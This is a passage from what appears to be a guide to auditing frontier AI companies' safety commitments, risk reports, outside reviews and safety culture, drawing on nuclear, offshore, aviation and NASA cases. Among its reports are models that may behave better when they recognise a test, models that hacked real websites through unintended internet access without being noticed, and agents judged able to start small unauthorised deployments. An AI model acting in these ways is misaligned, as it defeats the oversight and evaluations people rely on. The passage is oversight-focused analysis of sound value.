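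The evidence on Meta is thinner. The institute's summary gives no example of a sentence Meta changed, and in its main recommendations the institute asks Anthropic and Google, but not Meta or OpenAI, to restore their pause commitments. An auditor should compare Meta's versions before repeating the claim.

All these companies are moving towards conditional promises. The institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive would support a pause. But each would act only if well-resourced competitors, including those in China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify.

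### Costs that companies accepted

Companies do sometimes make sacrifices for safety, as OpenAI did when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also did so under its own policy. Version 2.2 required ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4 because the company could not show that the model was below the danger threshold, and Anthropic had them in place when it released the model.

The main safeguard against misuse was a set of classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the classifiers sometimes block legitimate requests, which annoys customers. Staff in many departments had to build them into products, keep them cheap to run and rule on requests for exemptions. He is unsure whether the goal was worth the effort.

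An auditor can count this as a kept commitment, since Anthropic did what its policy required even though it took staff time and lost some customers' goodwill. It is a modest test unless the safeguards also delayed the launch or lost the company significant sales. The launch schedule, the list of exemptions and the customer complaints would help determine whether they did.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic also forfeited a Pentagon contract by refusing a demand for unrestricted use of its model, because it was concerned about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Those concerns fall outside the Responsible Scaling Policy, so the refusal is not evidence that the company keeps that policy. It better supports Karnofsky's view that a company can act cautiously without binding itself in advance. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for the refusal and likewise has more hope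 for stands that companies take now than for promises to take them later.

Refusing a contract is easier to verify than keeping to limits under one. The institute also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, faced questions about the company's possible role in a military strike that reportedly killed around 120 children. He conceded that he did not know how the system had been used but maintained that the use did not cross the company's red lines, because a human had kept the final decision. If a company does not know how a customer uses its model, an auditor will struggle to confirm that the customer stayed within the limits.

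### How to judge an amendment

The timing of a policy change is the easiest thing to check. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy narrowed the ASL-3 security standard and took effect eight days before the company released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3. That timing is a good reason to ask whether Anthropic could have met the old standard on the release date, though it doesn't prove that the company would have failed.

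A company's stated reason for rewriting a commitment should hold up even without a looming deadline. Anthropic said the misuse risks behind ASL-3 came mainly from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, not from a few employees stealing the model. This is plausible, and an auditor would look for the same argument in documents written before the launch was close. An auditor could also use dated drafts to check Karnofsky's claim that he had pushed for version 3.0 since February 2025.

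Approval of a policy change matters only if the approvers could have refused. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the Responsible Scaling Policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to hold the company to its mission. Minutes would show whether the directors heard arguments against version 3.0 and whether the trust objected.

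Advance notice gives outsiders a chance to object before a change takes effect. Version 2.2 required Anthropic to publish a new policy "before any changes take effect". Some outsiders had seen previews of version 3.0, but Anthropic announced it on the day it took effect, which satisfies that rule only on a generous reading. The new version allows publication "prior to or on" the effective date, so the company no longer has to give advance notice.

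The last test is whether a new safeguard serves the same purpose as the one it replaced. The public can learn about a dangerous model from risk reports, and the trust's power over external reviewers makes those reports more credible. But neither requires Anthropic to stop training, as the old policy did. An auditor should compare new safeguards with those in the first version of the policy as well as the previous one, because a series of small, well-explained amendments can remove a commitment without any single change looking serious.

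## Periodic risk reports and their outside reviews

When Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause, it promised to publish regular risk reports. A risk report is a developer's written argument about how dangerous its models are and why its safeguards are enough. Anthropic has to state its conclusions and give evidence for them, so an outsider can check whether the evidence is good enough. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this several times.

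### What Anthropic has to report

A risk report covers every model Anthropic has released by a given date, whereas a system card covers one model at its release. The report also covers any internal model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research than earlier reports covered. Under the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic must publish a report every three to six months, no more than 30 days after the date the report covers. If it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks. For an internal model, it must publish the analysis within 30 days after determining that the risks are significantly greater.

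For each threat, the company describes what its models can do, which safeguards it has and how much risk remains. It also explains why it thinks the benefits justify the risk. It must report noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from those described in the previous report. An auditor might read that part first, because it should list the company's own lapses.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February covered four threats. The company rated the risk from automated research, in which AI systems speed up a technical field dangerously, as "very low". It rated sabotage by its own models, and help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, as "very low but not negligible". It rated help with new kinds of such weapons as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty".

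In August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed that the classifiers that block help with biological weapons had not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The gap was still open in February, when Anthropic listed real-time classifiers among its protections. The gap also reduces the credit Anthropic deserves for having its ASL-3 protections in place when it released Claude Opus 4. An auditor would ask who first noticed the gap and whether the people who wrote the February report knew about it.

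In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that he was sceptical of these reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it could have kept quiet. His praise depends on presuming that the company is "not silently omitting the worst of it". Outside reviewers can test that presumption only if they see more than the public does.

Anthropic's policy allows it to redact public reports for reasons that include legal compliance, intellectual property, privacy and the risk of spreading dangerous information. The company must disclose each redaction and aims to justify it briefly. External review is required only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and the redactions would prevent an outside reader from judging the company's conclusions.

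Anthropic itself decides whether a model is highly capable, and therefore whether an outsider must check the company's judgement. Under the July policy, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in pace for reasons plausibly linked to automated research. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also ask for a review, which is a useful safeguard only if the trust uses that power.

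### What other companies publish and governments receive

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta do most of their public risk reporting when they release models, in system cards or model cards. These cards can help customers choose a product, but they can leave out models that a company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues found that developers report outside checks inconsistently, and mostly in system cards. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were the companies' own. Some of the outside evaluators had received funding from developers they helped evaluate.

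OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives advice on testing models' capabilities and safeguards. Such testing is narrower than reviewing a company's whole argument about risk. A test might show that a filter blocks 95% of dangerous requests, but a reviewer would also ask whether 95% is enough and what happens to the other 5%.

Governments receive some documents that the public does not. Under SB 53, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. These summaries are due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, and are exempt from the state's public records law. Signatories to the EU Code must give the AI Office a report on each covered model around the time of its release, and must generally update the reports on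 their most capable models at least every six months. They need only publish summaries of these reports, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks.

Anthropic handles some of its legal duties in separate documents, so an auditor should ask for the public report and the government filings together. If a company told a regulator about a serious risk in March but left it out of a public report in April, the auditor would want to know why.

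### A correct conclusion with inadequate evidence

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) covers the February report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do an entry-level researcher's job and that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low. The model had reached the top of most of the company's tests for this kind of work, so the tests could no longer show how capable it was. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff instead.

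The survey's key question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", which covered staff who put the chance at 1% as well as those who put it at 45%. Even if all 16 staff had ticked that box, Anthropic would have learned only that they each thought the chance was below 50%, which is not enough to show that it was very low.

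Five of the 16 initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic messaged them and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It explained that the five had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never answered the question directly. Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no, and told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". In its original review, METR (2026) called this a significant problem. An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-up and one did not answer.

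METR saw only summaries of the follow-up messages and found no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. If any of the other eleven had misread the question and given an answer that implied too little risk, the follow-up would not have caught it.

The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Its opening line told staff that Anthropic would use the results to rule a higher danger level in or out, and the key question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR considered this framing and the small sample minor problems. It had significant concerns about the answer options and about whether staff can judge AI's effect on their own work. That ranking makes sense, because even 1,600 answers to the same question would have left a range from 0% to 50%.

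METR also found a gap in the argument itself. Suppose AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the research direction. Anthropic could truthfully say that AI had not fully automated its research, but progress might still speed up dangerously.

Even so, METR agreed that the risk was very low. Its own tests supported this conclusion, and the public had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field. Anthropic had also shared private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes, which helped but was not enough by itself. If METR had had only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion.

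Anthropic's conclusion was probably true, but the evidence in its report did not support it. An auditor should record these as separate findings, because a company that is right for poor reasons will probably use the same method on its next model, and this survey could have given the same reassuring result for a much more dangerous model. The months of public use that helped persuade METR came after the release, so they could not have informed the decision to release. The auditor should therefore judge that decision by the evidence available when it was made.

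METR expected Anthropic to correct the survey result, and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption. It published both versions and recommended that readers use the original. It also suggested fixing the survey by adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)" or letting people give any percentage.

### The sabotage report

Two months earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's separate report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6. METR agreed with the company's rating of "very low but not negligible" and found the evidence generally clear. It thought several supporting claims were weak without more analysis, but did not call the evidence as a whole inadequate.

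The main disagreement was about whether Anthropic's tests would catch a misaligned model. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed, and inferred that there might be more of the same kind.

Anthropic made a broader case on sabotage than on automated research. Its February risk report had 45 pages on sabotage and five on automated research. The sabotage case combined experience with earlier models, tests for dangerous goals and evidence about how well a model could hide its reasoning, so the conclusion depended less on any one test. But METR wrote that it would have been less confident about sabotage, too, without several weeks of public use free of major incidents.

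### A pilot at four companies

In both of those reviews, METR responded to an argument that Anthropic had written. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents METR's own assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The pilot covered each company's internal use of AI agents between 16 February and 16 March, whether or not the company was releasing a model.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast capabilities were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with the company on which confidential details METR could disclose, and then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but could not veto the report. METR concluded that the companies' AI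 agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments but could not have made them highly robust.

The terms still gave the companies a lot of control. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its confidential information. Companies could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR noted a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.

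A right to leave silently makes the published results hard to interpret. Suppose six companies join a pilot and two leave after seeing unflattering drafts. Readers would see four fairly reassuring results and never learn about the other two. Nothing suggests that this happened here, but the terms would have hidden it from the public. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of exit clauses, which may encourage companies to take part but let them withhold adverse findings from the public.

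METR was unusually open about its compromises. It depends on good working relationships with the companies, and it says this affected the pilot's design and some smaller decisions. It set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and leaving out weak, marginal claims is normal editing. But an auditor of a company's culture would still want those claims, because small unflattering details are often the best evidence of how people work. Nor can anyone use the report to tell which of the four companies is most careful, since it doesn't compare them.

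### Whether anyone reviewed the August report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) came out on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, so it met the policy's 30-day limit exactly. According to Mowshowitz, the Long-Term Benefit Trust had not requested an external review by then. METR later reviewed two sections, but neither review covered chemical and biological weapons, where Anthropic had disclosed the gap in its classifiers.

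The first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out on 20 October and was fairly light. It drew only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

A reviewer who works only from the company's document has trouble testing claims about what the company would notice. Anthropic argues, as part of its case on misalignment, that its monitoring would probably catch serious misbehaviour. Mowshowitz objects that in one set of tests, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. By his account, Anthropic noticed only during a large review of past records, begun after incidents at OpenAI.

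METR had much more access for its second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold".

Anthropic sounded more certain about the pace of its research in the public version of its August report than in the private one. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the company told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, because Anthropic thought its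 central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but readers could not tell from it how close to 2 the company thought it was.

The difference matters because a doubling of pace is part of the definition of a highly capable model, and so helps determine whether external review is compulsory. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic had already met it. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. An auditor who compares the public and private versions should look for changes in confidence as well as missing facts.

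Redaction also limits what readers can learn from METR's own work. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could freely share its main conclusions and publish a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But readers cannot check most of the reasoning, so they have to rely on METR's competence and independence.

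The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), signed by more than 100 researchers and others, says that independence requires evaluators to keep full editorial control, accept no payment that depends on their findings, and have no other significant business with the company. METR did not have full editorial control over its May and October reviews, because Anthropic could have vetoed them. Even an unused veto can affect a review, since a reviewer may soften a criticism to avoid provoking it. A right to redact trade secrets is easier to defend, as long as the reviewer can tell readers when a redaction matters.

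Anthropic has since offered better access. On 15 October 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access" and was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. It wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

### Reviews that arrive after the decision

| Anthropic report | Date of report | METR's review |
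|---|---|---|
| Pilot report on Claude Opus 4 | 26 October 2025 | Included with the report |
| Sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 |
| February risk report, automated research | February 2026 | May 2026 |
| August risk report, misalignment | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 |
| August risk report, automated research | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 |

The dates in the table understate the delay because the evidence is older than the report. For its pilot, Anthropic (2025) stopped collecting evidence on 20 August and finished the report 67 days later, about five months after releasing the model. The last review in the table came out 113 days after the date the August report covered.

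Models can change a lot in that time. METR began its official review of the February section on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and delivered both versions on 27 April. By then Anthropic had a much more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. A reader in May could learn from the review that Opus 4.6 had probably been safe, but could not apply that finding to Mythos Preview.

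The delay is partly built into the policy. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report before it goes to the board and the trust. When external review is required, the reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and have 30 days to comment. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board considers the report, and may later require this, but the executives would still have made their decision before the reviews were finished.

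Late reviews still have some value. Criticism of a survey question can improve the next survey, so a review of a company's methods stays useful for longer than a review of one model. Periodic reports can also cover internal models that are never released but might still cause harm. But an auditor checking a rushed release should not count a later report as evidence that the company was careful beforehand. The auditor needs the dated risk assessment that executives had when they approved the release, and any objections they had read. Evaluators who work inside the company could comment on that material in time if their access begins before the decision.

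### Whether companies act on what outsiders find

A review that arrives on time can still have no effect. In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three co-authors looked for public evidence that companies had responded to outside evaluations. They collected 449 reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and identified 1,120 separate findings. Of these, 211 were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and could indicate a credible hazard under the companies' own safety frameworks.

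The researchers classified 179 of the 211 adverse findings as significant risks and found no qualifying company response to 154 of them (86%). A response counted only if the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate step, such as a change to the model or a new restriction on access, and explicitly linked it to the finding. The researchers also found effects on public policy for 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case involved binding action.

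The 86% figure is the share of significant findings with no documented response. The share that led to action could be anywhere from 14%, if the documented responses were the only ones, to nearly 100%. A company may fix a problem without saying so to avoid advertising the weakness, or change a model for several reasons without naming any of them.

An auditor with internal access could narrow that range with little work. Most software companies already log reported faults, along with the date, the person responsible and the eventual fix. The auditor could choose 30 outside findings at random and trace each one through those records. A decision to do nothing might be reasonable if somebody had written down why. If the company had no record of a finding, it probably never considered it.

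## How other hazardous industries measure safety culture

An auditor can trace reported faults through a company's records to see how the company handles them. Whether staff report faults at all depends on the company's safety culture, which regulators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and aircraft makers have been trying to measure for decades.

### From Chernobyl to inspection reports

The term "safety culture" comes from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency. In its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident, the group concluded that plants needed a "nuclear safety culture" as well as properly approved procedures. American investigators had reached a similar view after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which they blamed more on management than on hardware. In 1991 the advisory group defined a safety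 culture as one that gives safety issues the attention their significance warrants. This definition is hard for an inspector to apply, because two people can easily disagree about how much attention a leaking valve warrants.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began publishing policy statements on safety culture in 1989, according to its *Safety Culture and Nuclear Reactors*, including one on whether workers could raise concerns without fear of retaliation. It went further after workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered serious damage to the lid of the reactor vessel in 2002. In 2011 it published a list of safety culture traits, such as a questioning attitude and a respectful work environment. Lochbaum (2014), in *NRC and Safety Culture*, complains that the NRC praised these traits without requiring plants to have them.

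The NRC does use culture in its inspections, though. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014) describe the method in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*. If an inspector finds a mechanic working without an approved work order, the inspector records the violation and can also label it with the wider weakness behind it, such as poor control of work. If four or more findings within 12 months have the same label, the NRC considers whether the plant is doing enough about that weakness, and opens a formal issue if it isn't. The case against the plant then consists of dated events, which its managers can check and dispute. An auditor could label the lapses in an AI company's compliance record the same way, and might find that five unrelated teams had all skipped a sign-off in the week before a launch.

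### Asking, reading and watching

Questionnaires are the cheapest instrument. Staff usually rate how far they agree with statements such as "Safety is just as important as production". NOPSEMA's *Human Factors* (2020), a paper by Australia's offshore energy regulator, points out that someone who thinks safety matters more than production and someone who thinks it matters less would both tick "disagree". Some people will also give their own view and others the company's.

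Interviewers can ask what a person meant and compare managers' answers with those of junior staff. Assessors also read incident reports and sit in on meetings, where they can note who raises a problem and how the chair responds, although people may behave better in front of a visitor. In 2010, consultants used a questionnaire and interviews to assess safety culture at Norway's rail administration. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) reports that the two methods gave different results and concludes that a questionnaire was not enough. Rolfsen's firm did the assessment, so it stands to gain when clients pay for interviews as well.

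NOPSEMA gives an invented example of how incident reports and interviews can reveal working assumptions that differ from the values employees state in a questionnaire. Every employee at a plant agrees that "I have the right to stop the job if I believe it is unsafe", but incident reports show that staff kept production running during several leaks. Interviewers then learn that the plant is hard to restart, that every unplanned stop cuts everyone's bonus, and that the company once fired a technician for stopping production during a leak.

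### Whether good scores go with fewer accidents

Morrow and colleagues tested this with unusually good data. In the summer of 2010, the US nuclear industry's own safety institute surveyed randomly chosen staff at 63 of the country's 65 nuclear sites. Of the 6,333 people invited, 48% responded, and 2,876 gave usable answers. The researchers averaged each site's scores and compared them with 11 measures of its performance in 2010 and again in 2011. In the table, −1 means that higher scores always went with fewer problems, and 0 means no relationship.

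| Measure | Correlation with culture score, 2010 | Correlation, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Accidents that injured staff | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

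Across all 11 measures, six correlations were statistically significant in the first year and seven in the second. Chance alone would produce about one significant result among the 22, so the relationship is very probably real, but it is modest. If both measures followed a bell curve, a correlation of −0.37 would mean that 62% of plants with above-average culture scores also had fewer shutdowns than average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. An auditor could reasonably use such a score to decide which plant to inspect first, but not to declare a plant safe. Morrow and colleagues add that nobody has established what score counts as healthy.

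Staff gave the highest ratings to statements about their own sense of responsibility, averaging 6.5 out of 7, but those ratings predicted almost nothing. Answers about whether people at the plant questioned things and reported problems predicted more, correlating at −0.48 with the next year's complaints to the NRC. People seem to describe their colleagues' habits more accurately than their own.

Other industries show relationships of about the same size. Morrow and colleagues cite three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Christian and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.39 between an organisation's survey scores and its safety outcomes across six studies, and Beus and colleagues found a correlation of −0.24 with injuries across 11. Correlations with safe behaviour are stronger, between 0.43 and 0.61, but the same employees usually supplied both the survey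 scores and the behaviour data.

A correlation between survey scores and accidents also doesn't establish which came first. Staff who have just seen a colleague injured will probably rate their company's safety lower, so the accident may have caused the bad score. Beus and colleagues found that injuries predicted survey scores better than the scores predicted injuries. The third meta-analysis, by Clarke, found the opposite. The link was stronger when researchers counted accidents after the survey (0.35, from six studies) than when they counted earlier ones (0.22, from 25). It is safest for an auditor to treat a bad score after a known incident as partly a result of that incident, and to give more weight to a bad score at a company with no publicly known incident.

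### The survey on Snorre Alpha

On 28 November 2004, gas escaped through the seabed beneath Snorre Alpha, a North Sea oil platform operated by the Norwegian company Statoil, while a crew was pulling pipe out of a damaged well. Lindberg's *Blowout on Snorre A* describes the sea "boiling" with gas while the platform's flare was still alight. Helicopters took most of the 216 people to safety. The last 35 stayed and pumped heavy mud into the well until it stopped flowing the next morning. Nobody died, which Norway's petroleum safety regulator attributed to chance and favourable circumstances.

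Researchers had surveyed the platform's safety culture a year earlier, with good results. Antonsen, in *Assessing safety culture*, compared that survey with two investigations of the blowout. NOPSEMA summarises the contrast:

| Subject | Survey in 2003 | Investigation after the blowout |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Rigorous | Not done, and poorly understood |
| Rules | Staff followed them | Staff routinely broke them |
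| Communication about safety | Strong | Poor |
| Priority | Safety | Production targets |
| Incidents | Staff reported them and the company learned from them | Many went unreported, and the company made little use of the rest |

The disagreement is probably partly because the survey covered the wrong people. Of the 28 rule breaches the regulator identified, 21 happened on land, where Statoil planned the job. Staff on the platform could answer honestly about their own work and still know little about how planners had assessed the well. Reusing a damaged well was also unusual, and people filling in a questionnaire mostly think of ordinary weeks. NOPSEMA also notes that employees like to think they are good at their jobs, so they may sincerely forget their shortcuts.

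The investigators were also biased, because they knew about the blowout and were looking for failures. Their account is still the more believable one, because they could check the plans against the rules, which a questionnaire cannot do. Statoil (now Equinor) accepted much of the criticism, and Equinor (2005) quotes an executive saying that it had "failed to live up to our own targets". The platform's chief safety delegate said it had been run like a supercharged car with too little maintenance. He said this after the blowout, but he might well have told an interviewer the same thing a year earlier. Hindsight is also a less likely explanation for the findings because Petroleum Safety Authority Norway found largely the same failures after a later incident at Statoil's Troll field, despite years of work to correct them.

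A second case comes from *‘Ladder’-based safety culture assessments inversely predict safety outcomes* (Boskeljon-Horst, Sillem and Dekker, 2022), which surveyed crews in a Dutch air force squadron a few weeks before a helicopter struck a light post with its rotor in 2013. For each of 28 subjects, crew members chose which of five descriptions best fitted their squadron, rather than agreeing or disagreeing with statements, and they weren't told which answer was considered "best". The squadron still came out well on balancing safety against the mission, but investigators later found that the crew had fallen short in this area.

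Their title claims too much for one accident and 31 questionnaires. To show that good scores predict accidents, they would also need to know how often squadrons with good scores had no accidents. The minority answers are more interesting. On one question, 32% of the crew members said people broke rules for operational advantage. On another, 26% said they could refuse a risky training flight but that nobody ever did. The researchers based their assessment on the most common answer to each question, so these warnings didn't affect it.

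Neither accident contradicts the nuclear results, because with a correlation of around −0.3, many organisations with good scores will still have bad years. It would be a mistake to stop looking for problems at an organisation because its score is good.

### A year inside Boeing

The US Congress ordered a much deeper assessment after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees approve parts of the company's designs on the agency's behalf. More than 1,000 employees have this role, and they depend on Boeing for their pay and promotion. Congress asked a panel of experts whether Boeing's safety culture was good enough for this arrangement to work.

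The panel met from March 2023 to February 2024 and published its conclusions in the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. One team read the company procedures among more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents. Another analysed seven surveys by Boeing and two unions. The panel also held more than 250 interviews at Boeing and the FAA, each lasting at least an hour, with people ranging from assembly workers to a member of Boeing's board. Some employees said that Boeing's lawyers had briefed them beforehand.

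The panel found a "disconnect" between senior management and everyone else. Since the crashes, Boeing had introduced a safety committee on its board, a chief safety officer, compulsory training and a confidential reporting system called Speak Up. But employees doubted that Speak Up was anonymous and preferred to report problems to their managers. The panel couldn't confirm that managers recorded these reports. Some managers who set salaries could also investigate complaints from their own staff, and employees hesitated to report problems for fear of retaliation.

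Some of the most telling evidence was in Boeing's own published documents. Its chairman told shareholders that safety "remains paramount", yet product safety determined only about 4% of executives' annual bonus for 2022. Boeing measured its safety training by how many people completed it, not by what they learned.

The panel found that many employees couldn't explain Boeing's safety culture programme, which had five components with names such as "Just Culture" and "Informed Culture". A mechanic can do careful work without knowing those terms, so this finding mostly reflects how well Boeing communicated the programme. The fear of retaliation is much more serious, because it affects what employees tell managers. The panel didn't say how many interviewees held each view, and its agreement with Boeing barred it from publishing proprietary material, so readers can't check how widespread the fear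 was. Serious quality problems at Boeing also became public during the review, and the panel acknowledged that these had "amplified" its concerns, which suggests that recent bad news can influence assessors as much as the staff they question.

Boeing did not dispute the findings. It said it supported the panel's work and had more to do, according to the New York Times article *Boeing's Safety Culture Faulted by F.A.A. in New Report*. In *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024), the FAA agreed with all 53 recommendations.

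### How NASA got used to warnings

The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the phrase "normalisation of deviance" in her 1996 book on the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets, and hot gas was never supposed to damage them. When engineers found damage after early flights, they analysed it, judged the risk acceptable and flew again, and each safe return made the damage seem more normal.

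On the evening of 27 January 1986, with freezing weather forecast, engineers at the booster manufacturer advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger. NASA managers challenged them to prove that the cold was dangerous, and the manufacturer's managers then overruled the engineers. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch the next day, and its crew of seven died. The presidential commission that investigated found that NASA had been under pressure from an unrealistic flight schedule. It also found that the engineers had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged seals. If they had included flights without seal damage, they would have seen damage on all four of the coldest flights and on only three of the 20 warmer ones.

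Vaughan argued that managers had largely followed NASA's procedures for accepting a risk. Somebody had analysed, approved and filed each exception. Her explanation is more troubling than the popular one, that managers knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. An auditor who checked only whether NASA had followed its rules might have found no problem.

Seventeen years after losing Challenger, NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. In January 2003, a piece of foam fell off the fuel tank during launch and struck Columbia's wing. Foam was not supposed to come off the tank, but it had done so on more than 80% of the missions for which NASA had usable pictures, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but managers didn't pursue them. The shuttle broke up on its return, killing all seven people on board. The investigators blamed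 NASA's culture as much as the foam. They described strong pressure to finish a section of the International Space Station by February 2004, and NASA had given managers a screensaver that counted down to that date.

The National Academies list the Columbia shuttle disaster, the Fukushima meltdown and the sinking of a South Korean ferry among disasters that investigators have blamed on culture. Culture is easy to blame after an accident. NASA had accepted many other anomalies that never hurt anyone, and an investigator who starts from the wreck sees only the one that did. Before an accident, an auditor can list the exceptions a company has approved and check whether the company justified them with new evidence or only with the fact that nothing went wrong last time.

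### What carries over to AI companies

Most of the methods would work at an AI company with little change. An outside auditor can choose staff at random, ask about their colleagues' habits, and compare answers across ranks. A frontier developer is much smaller than Boeing, so 100 interviews would cover a larger share of its staff. The auditor should report results by team, because the people who test dangerous capabilities may be a tiny minority whose answers barely affect the company average. If 40 of a company's 4,000 employees work on those tests and all rate the safety culture 1 out of 7, while everyone else rates it 6, the average is 5.95.

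It would be much harder to show that the scores reflect actual safety. Nuclear regulators can count unplanned shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation, and the industry agrees on what counts as a shutdown. AI companies have no agreed equivalent. State laws now require them to report critical safety incidents, but those should be rare, and a careful company that looks hard for incidents may report more than a careless one.

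There are also too few AI companies for this kind of statistical comparison. With 63 nuclear sites, a correlation of 0.25 is statistically significant. With six frontier developers, it would have to be 0.81, far stronger than any researchers have found in other industries. Morrow and colleagues cite a study of 13 oil and gas installations in which the results pointed in the expected direction, but the sample was too small to rule out chance. Researchers might do better by comparing teams or releases within a company, though they would need its permission and the results would describe only that company.

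Fast growth causes a different problem, because new staff have had little time to learn the company's working assumptions. If a company doubles its staff in a year and nobody leaves, half of survey respondents will have been there for less than a year, and many will never have seen a launch held back. They can repeat what they heard at their induction, but they can't yet know whether it is true. Surveys also miss people who left in frustration.

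Nuclear regulators watch minor events because serious accidents are so rare, but some harms from AI may come without smaller versions first. A model might help somebody make a biological weapon once, with no lesser attacks beforehand. NOPSEMA points out that the Longford gas plant, the Texas City refinery and the Macondo oil well all had very low injury rates before their disasters, and that explosions have different causes from injuries such as twisted ankles. Similarly, an AI company could receive few complaints from users and still be careless about whether its models help people make weapons.

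Failures of safeguards are easier to count because an auditor can record a lapse, such as the 11-month gap in Anthropic's classifiers, whether or not anyone exploited it. The auditor can also check how long such gaps last and whether the same kind recurs. A company that finds its own gaps within days probably has a better safety culture than one that learns of them a year later.

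## What employees and whistleblowers reveal about AI companies

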